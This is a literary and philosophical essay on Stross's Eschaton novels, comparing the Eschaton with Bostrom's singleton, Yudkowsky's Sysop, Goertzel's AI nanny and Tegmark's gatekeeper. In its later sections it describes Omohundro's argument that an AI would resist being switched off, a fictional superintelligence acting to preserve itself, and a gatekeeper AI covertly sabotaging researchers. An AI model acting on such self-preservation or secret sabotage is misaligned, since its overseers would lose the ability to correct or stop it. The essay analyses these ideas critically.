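In a star like the Sun, the pressure of hot gas in the core balances the star's weight, and fusing hydrogen into helium keeps the core hot. Much heavier stars go on to fuse heavier elements until the core is iron. Fusing iron absorbs energy, so the core collapses and the star explodes. Moscow's star was too light to reach that stage.

The attackers put iron in the star's core by tampering with time. According to *Bronze Sunset* (2023), a reader's blog post, the weapon runs time forward inside the core for billions of years until it has turned to iron, then returns it to the present. Markus writes that an iron crystal of equal mass replaces the core, and nothing supports the layers above it. Because the mass is the same, gravity pulls those layers inwards as strongly as before, but the pressure that resisted it has gone. In a star like the Sun, gas falling freely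 from the surface would reach the centre in about half an hour. It would strike the iron, heat up enormously and rebound.

The physics is more plausible than it sounds. A ball of cold iron with a third of the Sun's mass would be a little under twice as wide as Earth. If the rest of the Sun fell onto it, that would release about 5 × 10⁴² joules, roughly a twentieth of the energy of a typical supernova's blast. Only part of that energy would escape, so Fourmilab's figure of a hundredth is reasonable.

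"Billions of years" is less convincing, because a star like the Sun, left alone for that long, ends as a dense ball of carbon and oxygen. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated in 1979 that cold matter would turn to iron by quantum tunnelling, but only after around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. A crystal suggests cold matter, so Stross may have had Dyson's process in mind.

Kara.Reviews explains the novel's title as a reference to a causality violation. The violation occurs when the iron returns from the distant future, because it is then in the star before the fusion that made it has taken place. Ageing the core quickly would not violate causality, since clocks run at different rates in ordinary relativity too. The New Republic's admirals planned a similar route for their fleet, far into the future and then back.

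The weapon does not change Earth's past, but the inscription contains no exception for such cases. The Eschaton would have reason to worry anyway, because people who can bring the core of a star back from the far future can presumably bring back a messenger.

### The wrong planet

Markus calls Moscow's warships a second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and retaliate. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, Moscow's survivors launched them, but an automatic launch fits the plot better because it explains why the ships have the wrong target.

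Automatic retaliation makes sense as a deterrent because an enemy who could kill a whole government at once might otherwise expect no reply. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for this reason, though it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The planet Moscow's ships need no officers to start the attack. They also cannot investigate a crime, so they headed for Moscow's trade rival, New Dresden.

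Strategists in the 1960s called the resulting danger catalytic war, in which a third party starts a war between two others, for example by attacking one and leaving the other to take the blame. Moscow's deterrent might well have restrained New Dresden, but not people who expected the ships to attack someone else.

Killing the ambassadors continues the same trick. The killers need no codes of their own, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. New Dresden cannot easily defend itself either. Michael Battaglia (2018), on Goodreads, compares intercepting the missiles to finding a needle in a haystack. At 80% of the speed of light, the ships travel at most 28 light-years in 35 years. Without faster-than-light travel to bring the news, New Dresden would have seen Moscow's star explode only about seven years before the ships arrived.

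The Eschaton could blame the wrong party, as the ships did. Fourmilab's reviewer remarks that its "or else" applies to whoever was responsible, or whoever it concluded was responsible. The UN therefore has a second reason to identify the attackers, since an angry Eschaton with the wrong suspect would be more dangerous than Moscow's fleet.

### The ReMastered and their god

The culprits are the ReMastered, who owe their existence as a people to the Eschaton. Conor O'Connor (2007), reviewing the novel for Rambles.NET, compares the colonies to the Galápagos Islands, where Darwin found that animals had developed differently from island to island. Some of the cultures the Eschaton scattered prospered and others died out. The ReMastered festered but survived, and now they want to spread to other worlds.

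The villains' politics are easy to recognise. elfs (2007) points out in *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross* that one of them calls herself an "ubermadchen" and answers to an "overdepartmentsecretary". Other readers mention their eugenics, their German names and their habit of executing their own people. Several found them too crude to be frightening, and Fourmilab's reviewer called them "just over the top".

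The ReMastered can turn living people into puppets by taking control of their bodies. DD-B (2005), in *Book Note*, lists "neural spikes and meat puppets" among the novel's inventions, along with backed-up minds, cloned bodies and implanted memories. Anders Monsen (2005), in the libertarian newsletter *Prometheus*, thought the ability to control people this way made the ReMastered especially repugnant to anyone who cares about liberty. It also makes them dangerous to any system that depends on trusted individuals. Moscow's recall procedure relies on ambassadors to decide whether to send their codes, but the ReMastered might be able to take over an ambassador's body instead of persuading the ambassador.

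When someone dies, the ReMastered perform what O'Connor calls technological "last rites", with prayers, to capture the person's "soul" by recording the mind before the brain is lost. According to elfs, the unborn god will possess the thoughts of everyone the ReMastered have ever uploaded. Blogcritics says that their ideology centres on destroying the Eschaton and installing this god in its place.

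Fourmilab traces the ReMastered's religion to the physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that intelligent life would survive until the universe collapsed, and that computing power would be unlimited in the last moments. A mind at this Omega Point, as he called it, could bring back everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. Tipler thought of this as a scientific version of the Christian resurrection. The ReMastered limit it to the minds they have collected for their god.

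A believer can therefore kill people and think of it as saving them. O'Connor is reminded of the order "Kill them all. God will know his own", which a medieval chronicler attributed to a papal legate at the sack of Béziers in 1209. The doctrine is hard to apply to Moscow, though. The blast killed the planet's inhabitants at once, and most presumably died without last rites, so by the ReMastered's own reasoning their god lost nearly 200 million souls.

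The Festival also carries uploaded minds, but the duke of Rochard's World asks to join it. The ReMastered take people without their consent, to give them to something that does not exist yet.

### Why a rival is the threat that matters

Scott (2018), another reviewer on Goodreads, opens by asking what could kill a god. The Eschaton is vulnerable to changes to its past, though bombs seem useless against a mind that is spread over an enormous region and can blow up its attacker's sun.

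The Eschaton has protected its past so far because it can act on the past from the future, while the people it polices are stuck in the present with little idea of what it knows. It had Martin working in the New Republic's shipyard while the UN was still worrying about the fleet. Another superintelligence in the future could do the same. It could warn the ReMastered about an agent like Martin, recruit its own agents, or reach back to Earth before the Singularity.

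The inscription does little to protect the Eschaton from such a rival. It forbids causality violation, which rules out the shortcut that produced the Eschaton, but a society that worked slowly within ordinary physics could build a superintelligence without breaking the rule. The rival would first break it once it was powerful enough to get away with it. The ReMastered did not wait that long, and used a forbidden weapon before they had built their god.

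The two minds could coexist in one history if the Eschaton arises from Earth's computers and the unborn god arises later from the ReMastered. They conflict because the ReMastered demand that theirs be the only god, and because of what the Eschaton would have to fear if they succeeded. Each mind could then be safe only by preventing the other from ever existing.

This is also a good choice for the plot. According to elfs, the Eschaton's rule keeps the characters from a second Singularity, and Stross saw how much fun it would be to threaten that rule.

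### Why did nobody save Moscow?

The Eschaton can send information to its own past, so nothing should surprise it. After Moscow's star explodes, it could warn itself a year in the past, and its earlier self could hire somebody to break the weapon. Monsen noticed that the novel's Eschaton falls far short of this. He wrote that, for a being so close to a god, it seems "at times powerless or unwilling to interfere".

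One explanation is that the Eschaton's knowledge is limited. Herman is only a small extension of it, as Monsen says, and he sends Wednesday to find hidden information on her station. This puts her in some danger and would be pointless if he already had the information, so it is good evidence that he doesn't. O'Connor adds that the Eschaton has to obey the laws of physics.

Herman's friendship with Wednesday gave him an agent in the one system that lost its sun, but he could have approached her because of the explosion rather than in anticipation of it. O'Connor writes that she discovers her invisible friend at 12 and becomes involved in the conspiracy at 16. Blogcritics places her station 3.6 light-years from the star, so the radiation would take 3.6 years to arrive. If the crew evacuated when she was 16, the star had exploded when she was 12.

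The novel's dates are too unreliable to prove this. elfs gives her age as 17 at the start. The blog post *blowing up a star, and afterward* lists three different distances that the book gives for the station from the star: 1,393 light-days (3.8 light-years), one parsec (3.3 light-years) and a single light-year. At the shortest distance, the star exploded when she was about 15, well after Herman had chosen her.

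The Eschaton may instead have known about the ReMastered's weapon and preferred to stay hidden. Its preference for working through people who cannot give it away explains its use of Wednesday and Martin, but not why it would let 200 million people die. It stopped the New Republic covertly, and a flaw in the ReMastered's weapon would have been no more conspicuous than a flaw in a ship's drive. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the Eschaton would tolerate a successful violation of its ban on time travel.

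A better argument for restraint is that saving Moscow after the event would mean changing the history on which the Eschaton's existence depends. If Moscow's destruction is among the events that led to the Eschaton, undoing the explosion would risk its own existence. But the same reasoning would stop it from using foresight against anybody, and it seems to have used some when it placed Martin in the New Republic's admiralty in advance.

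The remaining explanation is that a contest across time has already begun. Scott reports that the explosion draws the attention of a small part of the Eschaton, but that something is preventing its future self from communicating with its earlier selves. He infers that the future Eschaton either no longer exists or is fighting a rival god.

Silence from its own future should alarm the Eschaton more than a mere lack of information would. Brun's factoring program, which receives its answer from its own future, cannot find an empty register if the machine is going to send something later. Likewise, if the Eschaton always reports back to its past self and one day hears nothing, then at some later time it is unable to report. It may be dead, or something may be blocking the channel. The rival cannot have erased the Eschaton's origins altogether, because the colonies and monuments are still there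 and Herman is still talking to Wednesday.

Of these explanations, the contest has the most support in the novel. Only it explains why the messages stopped, and it also explains why Herman knows so little and has to rely on whoever is available. But the god "may or may not exist somewhere down the timeline", as elfs puts it, and Stross never shows it acting. DD-B complained within months of publication that the book raises a possible threat to the Eschaton and never resolves it.

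The Eschaton, cut off from its future, still needs people to go where it cannot. Wednesday is a sensible choice, if a ruthless one, because she already lives on the station, Herman has trained her, and he can use her implants. But he cannot stay in contact with her aboard a faster-than-light liner, because the novels' instant communication relies on entangled particles that have to travel slower than light. Fourmilab's reviewer suspects that Stross breaks communications wherever they would be inconvenient for the story. Battaglia likewise complains that Herman gives orders and removes obstacles, then drops out of contact just when he could make a difference.

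Both complaints are fair, and they follow from putting Herman in the plot. In *Singularity Sky* the Eschaton could remain offstage because its plan worked. In *Iron Sunrise* Herman talks to a main character throughout her childhood, so Stross needs a reason for him not to tell her who killed her family. A conveniently dead communication line is the easiest one.

### A broken universe

Blogcritics found no loose ends in the story itself, while Monsen thought the ending demanded a sequel. They are probably talking about different things. One of the villains gathers the cast aboard the liner and explains most of the mystery, so readers learn who attacked Moscow, but not what happened to the Eschaton's future.

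The epilogue adds to the uncertainty. Rachel returns to the comic quarrel over her expenses, which turns into what Battaglia calls "a dark foreshadowing of trouble to come", and the book ends there. According to Kara.Reviews, a minor problem Rachel has at the start turns out to be linked to the ReMastered. If that problem is the audit of her expenses, their influence reaches the UN, which helps to enforce the Eschaton's rule.

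Stross never wrote the sequel. In a blog post of 30 September 2010, "Books I will not write #4: Space Pirates of KPMG", he said that mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the universe "broken". He returned to the subject in 2013 in "Crib Sheet: Iron Sunrise". According to the reader's notes *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), that article explains that the series ended because he had painted himself into a corner.

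*Birthday Review* gives a milder impression, that Stross had come to find the setting a bit stale. Boredom may have played some part, but "broken" is a stronger word and describes a different problem, since an author can return to a setting he is tired of.

Stross probably wrote himself into a corner with the contest across time. If the Eschaton recovers its foresight, it can defeat the ReMastered before they do anything, and there is no story. If the unborn god wins, it can remove the Eschaton from history, along with the colonies where the stories take place. If neither wins, both can keep revising the past, and readers have no reason to believe that any event is final, including the death of Moscow. Stross had invented the Eschaton to allow faster-than-light travel without this problem. This explanation of the corner is inferred from the plot, but it fits his view that things went wrong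 in the second novel, since the Eschaton's power is secure in the first.

Smaller errors would not have ended the series. *blowing up a star, and afterward* lists several that a copy-editor could have caught, including a garment that is white when bought and black when worn. Stross drafted the sequel soon after finishing *Singularity Sky* and revised or cut most of that draft before publication, so haste is not the obvious cause of the book's errors, although elfs supposes that he writes each story only once and works out the plot as he goes.

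*Space Pirates of KPMG* was also the working title of the third novel that Stross outlined and dropped. The title refers to the accounting firm KPMG, one of the world's largest, because the novel's pirates would rather audit a cargo than steal it. A return to the New Republic would have let Stross write another comedy about human institutions, far from the war between the gods but with that war still unsettled.

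Stross has not returned to the Eschaton series. In a December 2025 interview, when he was 61, he said he was working on two books in a new space opera setting, each about a different species in a different era. He planned to write only standalone novels, books with shared settings, and nothing longer than a trilogy, partly so that he would not leave a series unfinished and have his readers curse him for it.

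## Is the Eschaton a singleton, and is its restraint benevolent?

Stross's characters seem to live in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom required that this agency be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

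The agency need not be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads until everybody follows and enforces it. The machine comes very close to the Eschaton. Bostrom wrote that it might be almost undetectable in daily life and act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. He warned against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large bureaucracy, which tends to micromanage people and expand its own powers.

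### Does the Eschaton have the two powers?

The Eschaton more easily meets the test of controlling its domain. It has allocated more territory than any government in history, since it chose which planet each of nine billion people would live on. It collects no taxes, but Bostrom's definition requires only that an agency be able to exert control.

There is some reason to doubt that the Eschaton could run human societies. Blowing up a society's star is much simpler than governing the society. The Eschaton needed Martin, whom the New Republic nearly executed, to alter a few lines of code in one ship, and Herman cannot reach Wednesday once she boards a liner. The Eschaton may have little machinery of its own in the places it polices, or it may prefer to stay hidden. But it made all those planets habitable, so it could presumably administer them if it tried.

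The colonies' independence is another reason to doubt that the Eschaton is a singleton. Bostrom said that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. The novels contain many independent states, and nobody governs the Festival. But Bostrom also said that a singleton could contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The colonies fit that description if the Eschaton has authority over them, and on time travel it does, because its rule overrides any law they make.

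According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back but each party gains by going ahead. Time travel is a problem of this kind. A navy that arrives before its enemy is ready wins the battle, but everyone bears the danger to history. Without the Eschaton, states that distrusted one another would race to build time-travelling fleets. The Eschaton allows other arms races, and Moscow was free to build warships that could kill everyone on New Dresden. This selectiveness fits Bostrom's expectation that an agency with a decisive technological lead might stop others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security.

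It is harder to show that the Eschaton has the first of Bostrom's powers, the ability to prevent threats. It easily meets this condition in *Singularity Sky*, but in *Iron Sunrise* the ReMastered use a forbidden weapon on Moscow's sun, and something cuts the Eschaton off from its own future. If it could have prevented both and decided not to, it is still a singleton, though a negligent one. If it could not, it lacks this power. The silence from its future suggests that it could not, because an agency that depends on messages from its later self has no obvious reason to cut them off.

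Time travel also makes the test harder than Bostrom intended. His definition doesn't require a singleton to last forever, though he thought one might. A world government that fell after a thousand years would still have been a singleton while it lasted. In Stross's universe, a mind from a later age can reach back and attack an earlier one. The Eschaton is therefore supreme in the characters' own time only if nothing surpasses it later on, and the unborn god can threaten it without existing yet. The characters in the first novel can't check this, so they can say only that the Eschaton appears to be a singleton.

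If the Eschaton lost, its ban on time travel might survive it for a while. Bostrom described a code whose followers favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Earth does something similar on a small scale by selling starship drives only to buyers who accept inspection. But Earth inspects because it fears the Eschaton, and the practice would probably end once a state broke the ban and went unpunished.

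### Other designs for a superintelligence with limits

Several writers on AI have imagined a superintelligence that holds great power and uses little of it. Their proposals differ from the Eschaton in what the machine forbids, whom the rule protects and who chose the rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who wanted to learn how to build a "friendly" AI, sketched the Sysop scenario in 2001. A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence does the same for all the matter within human reach. People can do as they like with themselves and their property, but an attempt to harm someone who has not consented fails, like a command from a user without permission to run it.

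The Sysop's rule protects each individual. Yudkowsky offered it as a guess at what a friendly AI might decide to do, reasoning from the concern for people that its makers had given it. He did not want programmers to write the rule in advance.

A Sysop would have to be present everywhere, because people can harm one another anywhere. It would stop the New Republic's secret police, the Curator's Office, from holding prisoners, and it would stop the ReMastered from turning people into puppets. The Eschaton allows both, so it does not need to supervise everyday life. A reader who thinks the Eschaton too intrusive would find a Sysop far worse, though a prisoner of the secret police might well prefer one.

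In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI nanny that engineers might build sooner. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. After 200 years, a period Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

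Goertzel's nanny acts for humanity's sake, to give people time to work out what kind of singularity they want. Its designers choose its goals. Goertzel thought the most powerful governments could cooperate to put it in charge, or one party could install it without asking anybody. He described himself as a rebel and disliked the idea, but compared it to government, which he also thought offensive and necessary.

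Goertzel's nanny has two safeguards that the Eschaton lacks. He wanted it to have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, which would surely have ruled out the scattering. The nanny would also be temporary, because he thought a permanent restriction on new technology undesirable. He was less firm about this a year later in the abstract of his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, where the nanny may either delay the singularity or prevent it for ever. The Eschaton's rule has no end date, though it restricts much less.

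A limited superintelligence may be no easier to make safe than an unlimited one. *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in programming a fully friendly AI. Even an AI with a short list of duties has to interpret them as its makers meant. Nobody in Stross's history solved those problems before the Eschaton appeared, so if it is mild, that is because humanity was lucky.

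Two of the twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017) resemble the Eschaton's galaxy. Conn (2017) summarised all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. One of the two is the gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose makers instruct it to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People live among helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress stops for good. The makers choose the rule, presumably so that people can go on running their own affairs.

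The gatekeeper is the closest match, because it too has one prohibition and little interest in anything else. Tegmark suggests that a gatekeeper could discourage researchers, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work so discreetly that they might never notice. Herman did much the same to the New Republic's admirals.

But the gatekeeper bans rival minds, while the Eschaton bans only time travel, so the Eschaton's subjects can advance in ways the gatekeeper's subjects cannot. Some of the Eschaton's colonies have matched or overtaken Earth, and the Festival hands out machines cleverer than people without being punished. The drawback is that the ReMastered can start work on a god without breaking the rule, whereas a gatekeeper would have stopped them at the planning stage.

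Tegmark's protector god has a much larger aim, which is to maximise human happiness. It is all but omniscient and omnipotent, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. It has no public rule for anybody to obey. Conn does not say who chose its purpose, though its makers presumably did. By contrast, the Eschaton announces itself on every settled planet, though it hides much of what it does, and human happiness seems to play no part in its decisions about when to act. A protector god would have saved Moscow, probably by a run of apparent good luck.

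These likenesses do not show that Stross and the theorists borrowed from each other. He had finished a first draft by 1998, three years before Yudkowsky's scenario, and the other proposals appeared after both novels. Writers on AI seem to have used the Eschaton very little since. Bostrom's short list of references contains no fiction. Goertzel opens with what "we all know from SF books and movies" about the dangers of technology, but does not name a novel there. Even the academics who applied *Singularity Sky* to the real world chose other parts of it. Martin Hirst, the journalism professor, conceded that some experts doubted computers would match human intelligence by the 2030s, but thought Stross "right enough" about the speed of change. David Betz drew on the novel's telephones.

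There was at least some social connection. On Lebkowsky's forum in November 2003, a participant posting as RU Sirius said he had particularly enjoyed the novel's parody of the extropians. The extropians were enthusiasts for life extension, mind uploading and artificial intelligence who gathered in the 1990s around a mailing list to which both Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed.

### Why would it leave people alone?

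Stross never has the Eschaton explain its motives beyond the inscription, which at least suggests that it wants to go on existing. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that we should expect this of almost any capable agent, whatever it was built to do. His example was a chess-playing robot. It cannot win games while it is switched off, so if it understands its situation, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. The same is true of any goal that doesn't specifically favour the agent's own end, because survival helps to achieve it.

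The Eschaton's rule therefore reveals very little about its character. It would forbid people to erase it from history whether it loved humanity and wanted to keep looking after it, or was devoted to some project that no human could understand.

Self-protection can also explain the Eschaton's restraint. It has no need to act where nothing threatens it, and who governs Rochard's World makes no difference to its survival. Similarly, a householder who poisons the ants in the kitchen but ignores those in the garden is not being kind to the garden ants, though to them it might look like restraint.

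Goertzel did not think Omohundro's argument applied to his nanny. He called the argument mainly evolutionary, and said it concerned AIs competing for survival with others of roughly equal power. The nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences and built one, or it met alien minds. This seems to misread Omohundro, since the chess robot has no competitors either, only an owner who can switch it off. And in Stross's universe, being far more powerful than everyone else doesn't make the Eschaton safe, because people with a time machine can attack it before it had any power. Goertzel's exception, a rival built despite the defences, is more or less the plot of *Iron Sunrise*.

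Indifference doesn't explain everything the Eschaton does, however. Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal would also want resources, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything. An indifferent superintelligence might take apart inhabited planets without any ill will towards the people on them. The Eschaton instead made planets habitable and gave them away, which took more resources than doing nothing, even if it had plenty to spare.

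The Eschaton also tolerates a risk that a purely self-protective mind should find unacceptable. If each of a thousand colonies had a one in ten thousand chance per century of changing the Eschaton's past before anything stopped it, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 9.5% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. Exterminating the colonists would eliminate the risk, and the Eschaton has the weapons to do it. Self-preservation explains the rule against time travel and the exploding stars, but an agent with no other motive would have used the weapons more often, or never founded the colonies.

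The Eschaton may care about people to some degree, or it may need them. It lives far in the future, so the whole history of the colonies is in its past. If anything the colonists do contributes to what it becomes, wiping them out could be as dangerous to it as letting someone travel back in time. It may even have founded the colonies because its own records showed that they had existed. On this view, it leaves people alone for the same reason it forbids them to change the past. This is consistent with both novels but hard to test, because the Eschaton's history could have required anything it does, including destroying a planet.

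### Is it kind?

The best evidence that the Eschaton is kind is that it sent people to habitable planets and gave them cornucopia machines. Its ban on time travel required neither, and if it had only wanted to remove people from Earth, it could have sent them anywhere.

The narrowness of its rule also counts in the Eschaton's favour. It demands no tribute or worship in the inscription, and neither novel mentions a second commandment. Governments that take one emergency power usually take more, but Bostrom was right that a machine need not behave as they do.

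The Eschaton also lets people live badly, allowing the New Republic to exist alongside Earth's anarchists. The New Republic combines two of Tegmark's other futures, one in which society gives up modern technology and one in which a surveillance state bans dangerous research, although its founders feared unemployment, not AI. Bostrom suggests why this tolerance might be wise. When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these remedies is available if a singleton goes bad. He thought a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger, and the Eschaton's scattering of humanity produced such a variety.

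The remedies work poorly for the people who need them most. A farmer on Rochard's World can't emigrate, and censors keep him from learning how people live elsewhere. The freedom belongs mainly to whoever controls the colony. An outside power that refuses to overrule a government is also refusing to help that government's victims, and the Eschaton could help them easily. The usual defense of non-intervention is that outsiders understand a society badly and make things worse. That is true of most human armies, but it is a less convincing defense for a mind that can consult its own future.

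The scattering is much harder to defend. The Eschaton removed nine billion people without asking them, and because the wormholes also led into the past, the loss was worse than an ordinary deportation. Unless medicine had given them very long lives, those sent to the more distant planets were already dead, by Earth's calendar, when their families noticed they were gone. Nobody on Earth could have followed them or called them back. The Eschaton cannot easily claim, as rescuers sometimes can, that it had no time to ask, because it can send messages into its own past. Its best excuse would be that a warning might have changed the events that produced it, but that puts its own existence ahead of their consent.

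The same objection applies to the Eschaton's punishments, since an exploding star kills people who had no say in the offence. Anyone who objects to Moscow's warships because they threaten the innocent people of New Dresden must also object to at least some of the Eschaton's supernovae.

The rule exists for the Eschaton's benefit, as critics can also point out, but most other people benefit too, because everybody alive in the novels depends on the same history. A small change to twenty-first-century Earth would lead different couples to meet and have different children, and the billions of people descended from the settlers would never be born, so a human parliament that understood this might pass the same law.

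A benevolent Eschaton would probably allow some exceptions to its ban on time travel. The ban stops anyone from going back to warn Moscow, although a warning would save 200 million people and Moscow is a long way from the Eschaton's birthplace. An Eschaton acting for everyone's benefit would at least weigh those lives against the risk to everyone else. The inscription allows no exceptions, and its "or else" applies equally to people trying to prevent a massacre and people trying to cause one.

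People may be unfree even under a kind ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. The Eschaton's subjects are in a similar position. They have no vote, no court of appeal and no way to move out of its reach. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, a LessWrong essay about life under a superintelligence, raises the possibility that a ruling AI would at first leave people free in areas that mattered less to it, then gradually narrow that freedom. Nothing in either novel suggests that the Eschaton plans to do this. But its inscription threatens punishment without promising to leave obedient colonies alone, so even a colony that has obeyed for a thousand years has no assurance that the Eschaton will continue to do so.

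A promise from the Eschaton would not help much, because somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce it. The only candidate in the novels is the ReMastered's unborn god, and people who have met the ReMastered have good reason to prefer the Eschaton unchecked.
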